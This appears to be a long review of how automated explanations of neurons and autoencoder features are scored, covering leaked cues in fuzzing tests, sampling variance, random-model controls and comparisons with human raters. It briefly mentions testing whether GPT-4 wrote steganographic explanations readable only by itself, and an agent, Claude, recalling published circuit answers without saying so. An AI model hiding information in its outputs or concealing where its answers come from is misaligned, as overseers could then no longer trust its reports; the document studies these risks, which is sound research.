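In October 2026, Chen examined how well a simple rule could predict the activations in OpenAI's published data without the explanations. For each neuron, the rule predicts the same activity on every token of the first five texts in OpenAI's file, which are the texts that activate it most strongly, and no activity on the rest. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the rule averages 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, and it beats GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons. Chen calls the rule explanation-free because it depends only on how OpenAI put the test together.

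Predicting a neuron's average activation in a text for every token of that text does better still, with a mean score of 0.288. This is the highest possible score for predictions that don't vary within a text. It isn't a usable rule, because it requires the real activations.

GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have used the rule. Chen also thought of the rule after looking at the data, which gives the rule an advantage. The comparison still shows that someone with no idea which tokens fire could outscore GPT-4 just by knowing which texts are active.

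A small example shows where such a score comes from. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 8, 0, 0 on one text and 0, 0, 0, 0 on another. The average over all eight tokens is 1, and the squared differences from it add up to 49 + 7 = 56. Now predict 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second. The prediction's average is 0.5, its squared differences add up to 2, and the products of the two sets of differences add up to 4. The correlation is:

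*r* = 4 / √(56 × 2) ≈ 0.38

That is more than twice GPT-4's average, from a prediction that contains no information about which token fires.

Chen's formula for splitting a simulation score makes the problem visible:

*r* = *r*w √(1 − *η*²) √(1 − *η̂*²) + *r*b *η η̂*

The first term covers differences within texts, and the second covers differences between them. In the example, 8 of the 56 units of variation in the real activations lie between the texts, so *η*² is 1/7. The prediction varies only between texts, so *η̂* is 1 and the first term is zero. The two text averages match perfectly, so *r*b is 1 and the score is √(1/7), or 0.38. Other predictions for the same two texts split differently:

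| Prediction | Within texts | Between texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1 |

The second prediction picks the second token whatever the text is. It scores well only because the neuron happens to fire there. A prediction like this can also score well in a real test if the software always puts the strongest activation in the same position.

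Longer texts make it harder to score well by predicting only which texts activate a neuron. If half of the texts are silent and the others each have one active token out of 64, the same kind of prediction scores only √(1/127), or 0.09. For it to match the oracle's average of 0.288, the neuron would have to fire equally on about ten of the 64 tokens in each active text. Many GPT-2 XL neurons probably stay active over much of the texts that activate them most strongly.

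The split also gives some support to GPT-4's published scores. Chen reports averages of 0.143 for *r*w and 0.270 for *r*b. With the other averages, the formula gives about 0.13 from within texts and 0.02 from between them. The estimate is rough because multiplying averages isn't the same as averaging the products. Still, it suggests that GPT-4's low average mostly reflects a weak ability to pick out the right tokens, with little help from identifying the right texts.

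After the split, about 0.027 of the commercial model Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 comes from differences between texts, and only 0.010 from differences within them. Picking the right texts is still a success if the explanation made it possible. Jev's lead disappears when Chen compares ranks instead of activations, with an average rank correlation of 0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4.

### Marks that give away the answer

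The cues are stronger in fuzzing, where a scorer decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. Chen analysed the results of 1,001 such tests from Neuronpedia, covering 500 random autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small. A typical test has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that don't.

The software cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token 91.3% of the time. It then marks the strongly active tokens in these texts and random tokens in the non-activating texts. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations averaged 0.838.

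The number of marks is almost as revealing. In an activating text, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation, but in a silent text it sets the number of marks to the average number of tokens with any activation. Silent texts therefore average 3.6 marks and activating texts average 1.9. A rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969.

The second result is more secure because the rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions in the silent texts. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and inferred which version had produced them. If the marks in the silent texts were at other random positions, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear.

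Changing the software has tended to replace one cue with another. Neuronpedia's newer tests on Gemma-2-2B use texts of 127 tokens in which the peak can be anywhere, which reduces the centre rule's score to 0.552. But counting the marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though this result comes from only 27 tests of 12 features. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres the texts by default, but it always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in silent texts. Only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there, so answering "no" whenever that token is marked scores ½ (0.957 + 1), or about 0.98.

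Chen's general solution is for the software to choose the marks for silent texts from the same distribution as those for activating texts. It could do this by copying the positions of the marks from a random activating text of the same length. Any rule that used only the marks would then score 0.5 on average, the same as guessing. Chen has not yet built or tested a set of texts marked this way.

### Whether the cues change the conclusions

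A language model may not use a cue that is present in the data. The best evidence would come from texts where the cue points to the wrong answer, but Chen found only 16 of these for each of three scorers. Eleven were activating texts without a mark in the centre, and the scorers correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of them. The other five were silent texts with a mark in the centre, and all three scorers correctly rejected every one. So the scorers rarely followed the position cue, though 16 texts are too few to rule out that they used it. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because they tended to do better on features for which counting the marks also worked well.

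Training a scorer on such data is riskier, because the scorer can learn any pattern that predicts the answer. Chen trained a small model on stored texts from 360 features to predict which tokens activate each feature. It scored 0.526 on features not used in training. An identical model trained with only blank explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On texts without the position cue, the first model's score fell to 0.193.

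To make those texts, Chen first joined stored texts in groups of four, but this only moved the peaks to four predictable places. A rule that predicted activity at those places scored 0.496, and Jev scored 0.476. The second attempt used 64-token stretches of ordinary web text, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. On these, predicting activity at the centre scored 0.003, and predicting it at the best single position, chosen afterwards, scored 0.015.

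On the new texts, scores clearly depended on the explanations. Across 49 features, Jev averaged 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations of other features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using OpenAI's single-pass method, averaged 0.194 and 0.019. The new activations had also never been published before. OpenAI's neuron data has been public since 2023, and Jev may have been trained on it, since Jev's developer has not disclosed the training data.

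Anyone who repeats this work has to start each text with the special marker used when the autoencoder was trained. GPT-2's internal values are about 29 times larger than usual at the first position of a text. When Chen left the marker out, the first real word took that position and received most of the measured activation. The recalculated activations then had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when the marker was included.

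Chen also tested whether the position cue changes which features seem well explained. Jev's average simulation score was 0.478 on the stored texts and 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the new texts. The new texts were also longer and included a larger share of random text, so the cue may not have caused the whole drop. The order of the features stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This result did not meet the standard Chen had set in advance for showing that the cue changes the ranking.

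That test could miss a moderate effect. On artificial data, it detected the position cue only when the cue had a weight of about 60% or more in the scores. Together, the results are a good reason not to compare a score of 0.48 from one test with 0.33 from another, but a much weaker reason to reject rankings of features within a single test.

Removing a cue from a test can also create a new one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines a related test of how much an explanation helps a language model predict another model's answers. The predicting model often solves the task itself, so the explanation makes little difference. Replacing the names of the possible answers with neutral labels can prevent this. But explanations can then score well by revealing which label stands for which answer, even if they contain no information about the model being explained.

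### Different samples, different rankings

The cues that Chen found are present every time someone runs the same test. Scores can also change from one run to the next. Van der Ben and colleagues used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B to compare the effects of changing the scoring process with the effect of switching to another type of autoencoder, which is often the difference researchers want to measure.

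The table shows how much of the variation in scores they attributed to each source, in percent:

| Test | Model | Source of text | Draw of examples | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation | Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection | Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection | Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
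| Fuzzing | Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |

The type of autoencoder never accounts for more than 15%. These figures are approximate and come from only three types of autoencoder, two explainers and five draws. The paper's main text gives slightly different numbers from its appendix, but the conclusion is the same with either set. For example, the effect of the draw on Pythia's simulation scores is 59% in the main text and 50% in the appendix.

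Some of this variation is legitimate, since a feature that responds to computer code may be harder to explain from Wikipedia articles. But the scores also differed between two general collections of web text, where specialised features are less likely to be the reason. Drawing new examples from a single collection should matter even less, yet it had the largest effect on simulation scores.

The effect can be large. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote the same phrase in three of the five draws, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.73, 0.25 and −0.01. The detection score was 0.65 each time. Checking that the explanations agree would therefore not have revealed this variation.

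The ranking of features was just as unstable. For simulation, the ten highest-scoring features in two draws overlapped 0.82 times as much as expected by chance on Pythia, and 0.97 times as much on Apertus. With about 240 features, two random groups of ten would share fewer than one feature on average. Someone who chose the "best explained" features from one draw for closer study would probably choose almost entirely different ones from the next.

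The average scores suggest that the draws cause part of the problem. Over five draws, Pythia's average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 and Apertus's from −0.13 to 0.46, and the draws ranked in the same order for both models. Random differences between features would mostly cancel out in averages over more than 150 features, and they would not produce the same ranking in both models. Something about each draw, perhaps the order of the chosen texts or the spread of their activations, probably moved all its scores together.

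A shift of that kind lowers the intraclass correlation, the researchers' main measure of reliability, even if the features keep their order. The overlap between top-ten lists is better evidence, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. It's uncertain how far the result applies to GPT-2 XL, because the researchers in this study prompted the simulator for one number per text rather than one per token.

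The study measured whether scores are repeatable, but repeatable scores can still be wrong. For example, a test with a strong position cue could give the same misleading result every time.

### High scores in models that have learned nothing

Even an accurate, repeatable score may reveal little about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's parameters with random numbers, keeping the average and spread of each weight matrix. Then they trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and randomized models and used fuzzing to score explanations of 100 features from each autoencoder.

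In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that explanation scores could distinguish a trained model from a random one, but their model had only one layer.

As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's usual starting list, so the same word had different numbers every time. Fuzzing scores then fell almost to the level of guessing, so the random models did not score well simply because the test was easy to pass. The drop is also some evidence that the scorer was not relying on cues in the marks, assuming the version of EleutherAI's software they used had such cues.

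A network with random weights can produce features with accurate explanations because it still processes its input consistently. If "Friday" always starts as the same list of numbers, the word tends to produce similar activations even after several random layers. An autoencoder can then find a feature that fires on "Friday" and almost nothing else. The explanation "the word 'Friday'" is correct and deserves a high score, even though the network has learned nothing about Friday.

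To look for differences that the scores had missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *i* in the texts that activate the feature most. *H* is 0 for a feature that fires only on "Friday" and ln 7, or about 1.95, for one that fires equally on all seven days of the week. In the trained models, *H* rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there depend less on individual words. In the random models, *H* was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

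So the trained models did have different features, and the fuzzing scores didn't show it. This result means that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have found anything meaningful in trained models, though Heap and colleagues state that it doesn't mean they find nothing meaningful. *H* isn't a full measure of meaning either, because a feature that fires on unrelated words can have a high *H*.

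The same question applies to OpenAI's neurons, particularly in the early layers of GPT-2 XL, where a table of average activations for each token predicted activity better than GPT-4 did. Heap and colleagues studied autoencoder features, so their results don't answer it. One would need to score neurons in a copy of GPT-2 XL with random weights. If those scores also averaged about 0.15, the published average would not be evidence that the explanations describe anything the model learned.

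### Autoencoders with random parts

The autoencoder itself can make scores misleading. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds when it fires. In the baseline that came closest to an ordinary autoencoder, the decoder's directions started out random and training could turn each one by at most about 37 degrees, while the encoder could learn freely.

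GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for 200 features of each autoencoder. It then judged whether each of 100 texts per feature activated that feature, and half of them did. Its accuracy averaged 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders and 0.87 for the baseline, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The two also scored about the same when the researchers used features to edit facts in the model's answers (0.72 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.73 for the baseline).

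A direction that must stay within 37 degrees of a random starting point is very unlikely to match any particular direction the model uses, because a 2,304-dimensional space has so many other directions. A high explanation score therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has found one of the model's own units.

The closeness of 0.87 and 0.90 is less surprising given that explanations describe when a feature fires, and the encoder that determines this was still trained. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. So features that fire haphazardly do tend to score lower, but the scores depend little on whether the features' directions are meaningful. The explanation scores also come from a single training run of each autoencoder, so the gap of 0.03 could be partly chance.

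Their other experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, and each accounted for about 71% of the variation. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

The researchers present these results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not as proof that autoencoders don't work. The problem with decoder directions doesn't apply to neurons, because the language model itself fixes a neuron's input and output weights.

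### Controls to run with every score

A careful user can look for most of these problems by running four controls on a few hundred neurons or features:

1. Score each unit with the explanation of another unit, using the same texts. If the score barely falls, it doesn't depend on what the explanation describes. Explanations of randomly chosen units are usually easy to beat, so a stricter version swaps explanations between units that respond to similar text.
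2. Find the best rule that ignores the explanations, and report its score next to the real one. Chen recommends rules based on the position of tokens, the number of marks and the order of the texts. It is best to choose the rules before looking at the data. For simulation, the report should also give the part of the score that comes from within texts.
3. Run the whole process on a copy of the model with random weights, including writing new explanations. For autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues recommend also training versions with a random encoder or decoder, using the same data and settings.
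4. Repeat the process with new draws of examples. van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the overlap between top-ranked features is less than twice what chance would produce. Choosing examples separately for each unit helps to prevent a single unusual draw from shifting every score.

On the GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev's average score of 0.197 falls almost to zero with shuffled explanations, so the explanations contain real information. But 0.197 is lower than what Chen got from the order of the texts alone, so the overall score cannot show how well the explanations identify individual tokens.

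These controls are cheap compared with explaining a whole model. The second requires no language model. The others add one shuffled test, four extra draws and one random model, so the sample must be scored seven times instead of once. At the 2024 price of about 1.3 cents per feature for detection and fuzzing with Llama, all seven rounds would cost about $36 for 400 features, plus the cost of writing new explanations.

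## Checking the automated scorer against human judgement

Using a model in place of a person to judge explanations is justified only if the two would agree about the same explanation. Shuffled explanations and randomised models can test whether a score depends on the explanation, but not whether a person would agree with the score. OpenAI tested for this agreement in 2023, using paid contractors who wrote and evaluated explanations.

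### People and GPT-4 on the same neurons

According to Atkinson and Feucht, human raters tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores. The comparison was partly a test for steganography, or hidden writing, since GPT-4 might write explanations in a code that only it could read. Such explanations would score well but readers would dislike them, so the raters' preferences suggest that they were not common.

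However, people can prefer one explanation to another even when both are wrong. For the feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", most people would prefer "the word 'stop'" to "traffic", but both are inaccurate. Huang and colleagues also found that scores above 0.8 had almost no relation to accuracy. The preference result therefore supports using the score to separate good explanations from bad ones more than it supports using it to rank the good ones.

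People were also better simulators than GPT-4, and GPT-4's mistakes probably lowered the scores of some explanations more than others. "A number that breaks a sequence" is harder to apply than "the word 'Friday'", so scores from an imperfect simulator would favour simple explanations over subtle ones, even where a person could use both.

Bills and colleagues state that even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans did. If the GPT-4 simulator was biased towards GPT-4's own wording, that would have put the human explanations at a disadvantage, which makes their higher scores more convincing.

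### Did machines overtake people?

Seventeen months later, Choi and colleagues at Transluce got the opposite result. They described a sample of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by hand and compared their descriptions with automated ones. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. For example, one neuron fires on text about reinforcement learning, a method of training AI through rewards. The automated description, "technical terms related to reinforcement learning" followed by three examples, scored 0.83. The human description had the same subject and a longer list of examples but scored 0.74, although it isn't obvious that the automated one is more accurate.

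The simulation score may be biased towards the automated descriptions in this comparison because Transluce had already used it to pick each one from 25 candidates. Suppose all 25 are equally good, but their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 because of how the simulator responds to their wording. The highest-scoring candidate will then be about 0.06 above the average, which is the whole gap between 0.61 and 0.55. Using new text for the final comparison doesn't remove this advantage if the simulator responds to the same wording in the same way each time.

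The simulator was also trained on machine-written descriptions, so it may handle their style better than a person's. Transluce's result is still good evidence that cheap machine-written descriptions can match human ones on this measure. To find out which are more useful to people, researchers would have to have new readers predict activations from each kind.

According to Atkinson and Feucht, SASC's explanations of units in BERT also scored higher than human ones, but the score was again the one used to select SASC's explanations. In a fairer comparison, human judges assessed descriptions of artificial neurons with known meanings. They slightly preferred descriptions from MAIA, the agent that runs its own experiments, to those from people with the same instructions and tools. EleutherAI likewise found that language models and people arrived at similar explanations. These results suggest that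 by 2024 the best systems explained units roughly as well as people did, at least when the units could be described briefly.

People who competed with GPT to explain neurons on Neuronpedia sometimes disputed the scoring. One complained of "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and another thought the top-scoring explanation overgeneralised. These are anecdotes from people who wanted to win, but overgeneralisation is also the fault that Huang and colleagues measured.

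### Removing the explanation

A low score can mean a bad label, a bad simulator or a neuron with no clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, isolate the last possibility by leaving out the label. They show a person or a model five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and ask which is the odd one out. Here is a made-up example, with the marked tokens in bold:

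1. The office closes early on **Friday**
2. We met every **Monday** last spring
3. She baked **bread** for the party
4. The market opens on **Sunday**
5. They fly home on **Tuesday**

The third text is the intruder. In the real test, each text has 32 tokens, and the four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. The intruder activates some other feature, and the software marks random tokens in it, as many as the activating texts have marked on average. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time.

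The two researchers did the human evaluation themselves, on 105 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the top of the range. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, which is high given how noisy the human scores were. With 15 questions and a true accuracy of 64%, chance alone moves a feature's score by about 12 percentage points. The humans mostly found features easier than Claude did, so Claude doesn't seem to have relied on patterns too obscure for people. Model size mattered, since Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ones.

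Paulo and Belrose also compared the human results with cheaper tests of the same features:

| Automated test | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Example embedding | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder test by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

Example embedding uses a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measures whether texts that activate the neuron are more similar to one another than to other texts. The method worked this well only after the researchers trained the model on similar data; the correlation was 0.42 without that training.

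This table is the best available support for using fuzzing in place of people, but some of the agreement could come from a shared cue. The top three tests all mark tokens, as the human test did, while detection does not. The intruder's marks fall on random tokens, so a reader may notice that they look arbitrary without understanding what the other four examples have in common. The human raters had also designed the test, so it would be useful to repeat it with people who hadn't.

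The intruder test can't check an explanation, because the people taking it don't read one, so it is most useful alongside a test that can. If people find the intruder easily but the explanation scores poorly, the feature probably has a visible pattern and needs a better description, as the feature labelled "the dollar sign symbol" did.

### A substitute rater for images

The strongest evidence that a machine can replace human raters comes from image models. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the test from their 2023 study, in which people chose which of two new images activated a unit more. They replaced the person with DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of images as people do. The probability that it makes the right choice is:

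*p* = *σ*(*α*[(*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)) − (*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻))])

*E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating examples, and *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ are the new images that activate the unit strongly and weakly. *s* is the average similarity between a new image and a set of examples. *σ* converts any number into a probability, and *α* sets how confident the choices are. Suppose *q*⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, while *q*⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The outer bracket is (0.60 − 0.30) − (0.35 − 0.45) = 0.40, so *p* is above one half and the choice is right. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such choices.

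Across the units from the 2023 study, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because each human score came from about 30 responses and was partly due to chance.

They then used the score to predict how well people would do on units no one had yet tested. In each of two models, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units, and recruited 236 people to do the task. People did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones, with random units in between. This is better evidence than the first correlation, because the researchers could not have adjusted the score to fit answers they hadn't yet collected.

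With the automated score, the researchers could cover more than 70 million units in 835 models, whereas their 2023 study cost at least $12,000 for 767 units. But the score has the same main weakness as the human test. The new images come from the extremes of each unit's range, so the score does not measure how well anyone understands the rest of that range.

A later human study shows why it is still worth testing people directly. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that models that classified images better tended to have less interpretable units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no correlation between interpretability and performance. It analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants, who predicted where features would fire on new images and described what the features represented. It covered only six models and used autoencoder features instead of the models' own units, so both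 findings may be right.

Evidence that one automated score matches human judgement doesn't validate other scores. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the standard interpretability measures for image autoencoders did not correlate with one another. A score based on captions did match people's judgements of explanation quality in a user study.

### When the human answer is unreliable

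Human judgement is the standard in these comparisons, but published human explanations can be wrong too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain the parts of six circuits that researchers had already analysed. Most parts were attention heads, which move information between tokens. GPT-5 then judged which published explanation each of the agent's answers matched. The agent did fairly well by this measure, and so did a simpler system that read a fixed set of results once.

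Some of the mismatches came from the published explanations. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the team checked 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the literature.

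Matches could also be misleading, because Claude might have remembered the published explanation. One of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the team asked Claude directly about this circuit, it listed specific heads and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the paper. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original, so a reader could easily have missed the problem.

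The team mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones to find out how much Claude relied on memory. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, which shows that Claude needed the real results. It is less clear why accuracy held steady before that point. Claude may have been filling gaps from memory, or it may have recognised the pattern despite the noise.

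The same risk applies to any set of human labels that has been online long enough to enter a model's training data. Researchers should therefore test a new explainer on at least some units whose human labels have been kept private.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The team swapped the weights that control which tokens each head attends to, then separately those that control what it passes on. They used the change in output as the distance between two heads. A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the published human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groupings averaged close to zero. The test checks which heads belong together, but a correct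 group can still have a wrong description.

### Sending experts to the doubtful cases

*DECODE* (November 2026) is a system that combines automated scores with a limited amount of expert time. Three language models independently explain each of the 16,384 features in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, and three tests (fuzzing, detection and embedding) score every explanation. The software also measures how much the explanations agree by splitting them into phrases and grouping phrases with similar meanings. If each model writes one phrase, three matching phrases give an agreement score of 1 and two matching phrases give 1/3.

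Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because explainers and scorers may share errors or may not be honest. The system therefore shows this agreement on the same screen as the texts that activate the feature, to help an expert decide. The expert first compares similar pairs of features, then judges whether the explanations fit, and then looks for the cause of any failure. Each feature ends up in one of five categories. The last column gives the number of features in each category for each of the three experts who tried the system, including features labelled automatically.

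| Category | Meaning | Features, by expert |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 / 18 / 42 |
| Well-explained | The explanations fit the activating texts | 8,403 / 7,567 / 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The explanations miss a pattern in form, such as a shared prefix | 70 / 1,187 / 820 |
| Missed context | The explanations miss a shared topic or tone | 731 / 243 / 590 |
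| Noisy activation | The activating texts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 / 7,369 / 7,613 |

One pair of features shows why the first category needs a separate step. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both explanations were accurate, and an expert noticed the arbitrary division only when reading them side by side.

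A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, learns from the expert's decisions and labels the remaining features. The expert first judges typical cases, then those where the classifier's predictions are least certain, and finally those where two other classifiers give different labels from it. Each expert made between 138 and 168 judgements in about two hours.

To check the results, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had assigned to a final category. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories:

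| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, including automatic labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert's own judgements only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Automatic labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' own judgements were much better than the labels the classifier derived from them. For the later steps, the classifier uses only 11 summary numbers per feature and none of the text, so it can't distinguish two faults that produce similar numbers. The 233 features also include many that the system chose because they were difficult, so the classifier may do better on the rest. The combined result of 0.62 doesn't show this, because at least one expert had judged every feature in that comparison by hand.

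Human judgement helped most with noisy features, which lack a pattern. Automated scores alone identified only 10% of these features and classed 58% as well-explained, while experts using the classifier identified 67% to 87%. The experts were also stricter, identifying fewer of the well-explained features than the scores did.

All three experts agreed that noisy features were the main problem, and the study supports that broad finding. It doesn't justify using the label on a single feature to decide why its explanation failed, because the experts' counts of features with missed syntax varied 17-fold. The reference labels are also one researcher's interpretation, made after reading Claude's reasons, and the study covers only one autoencoder.

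### Spending a small human budget

The experts in *DECODE* took about 47 seconds per judgement, while the researcher who made the reference labels needed about two minutes per feature. At two minutes each, 400 judgements would take about 13 hours and cost about $930 at the experts' rate of $70 an hour. They could reasonably be divided into 200 for a random audit, 100 for cases where scorers disagree, and 100 for the units that matter most.

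The random audit comes first because nothing else shows how often the labels are wrong overall. With 200 units, the estimate is accurate to within about 7 percentage points. One of the DECODE experts asked for a similar check on a random sample of the features the classifier had labelled with confidence. Two people should judge some of the same units, since a scorer can't be expected to match people much better than they match each other. *Beyond Top Activations* used crowd workers, and its supplement suggests that letting raters mark a case as indeterminate could improve such checks.

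Features on which two scorers disagree are a good place to look for wrong labels, but a bad sample for estimating how many labels are wrong overall. Suppose two scorers disagree about 1,000 of 10,000 features. A random audit of 200 features finds 30 wrong labels, and a targeted check of 100 disagreements finds 60. Pooling the two samples would suggest that 30% of all labels are wrong, while the random audit alone gives the right estimate of 15%, or 1,500 labels. About 600 of those are among the disagreements. The other 900 are among the features on which the scorers agree, so the targeted check would miss them.

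The kind of disagreement can also suggest what to fix. A high detection score with a low fuzzing score often means the explanation has the right topic but the wrong tokens. If the explainers disagree but people can easily find an intruder, a new explanation is worth trying. If one expert finds a case borderline, a second should review it, and the decision should be recorded as a rule for similar cases.

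The last 100 judgements could cover 50 units whose labels would affect a real decision, such as whether to change a neuron or report a safety problem, with two people checking each unit. Each person should read the activating texts and write down a meaning before seeing any explanation. One DECODE expert read the models' explanations first and later had to reverse three labels. Another wanted to type in new sentences and see whether the feature fired, which would help with these units. To test the explanation "days of the week", for example, a rater could try "Thursday" at the start of a sentence and "Facebook" after "on". If the decision depends on how the unit affects the model's output, the rater also needs to change the unit's activation and see how the output changes.
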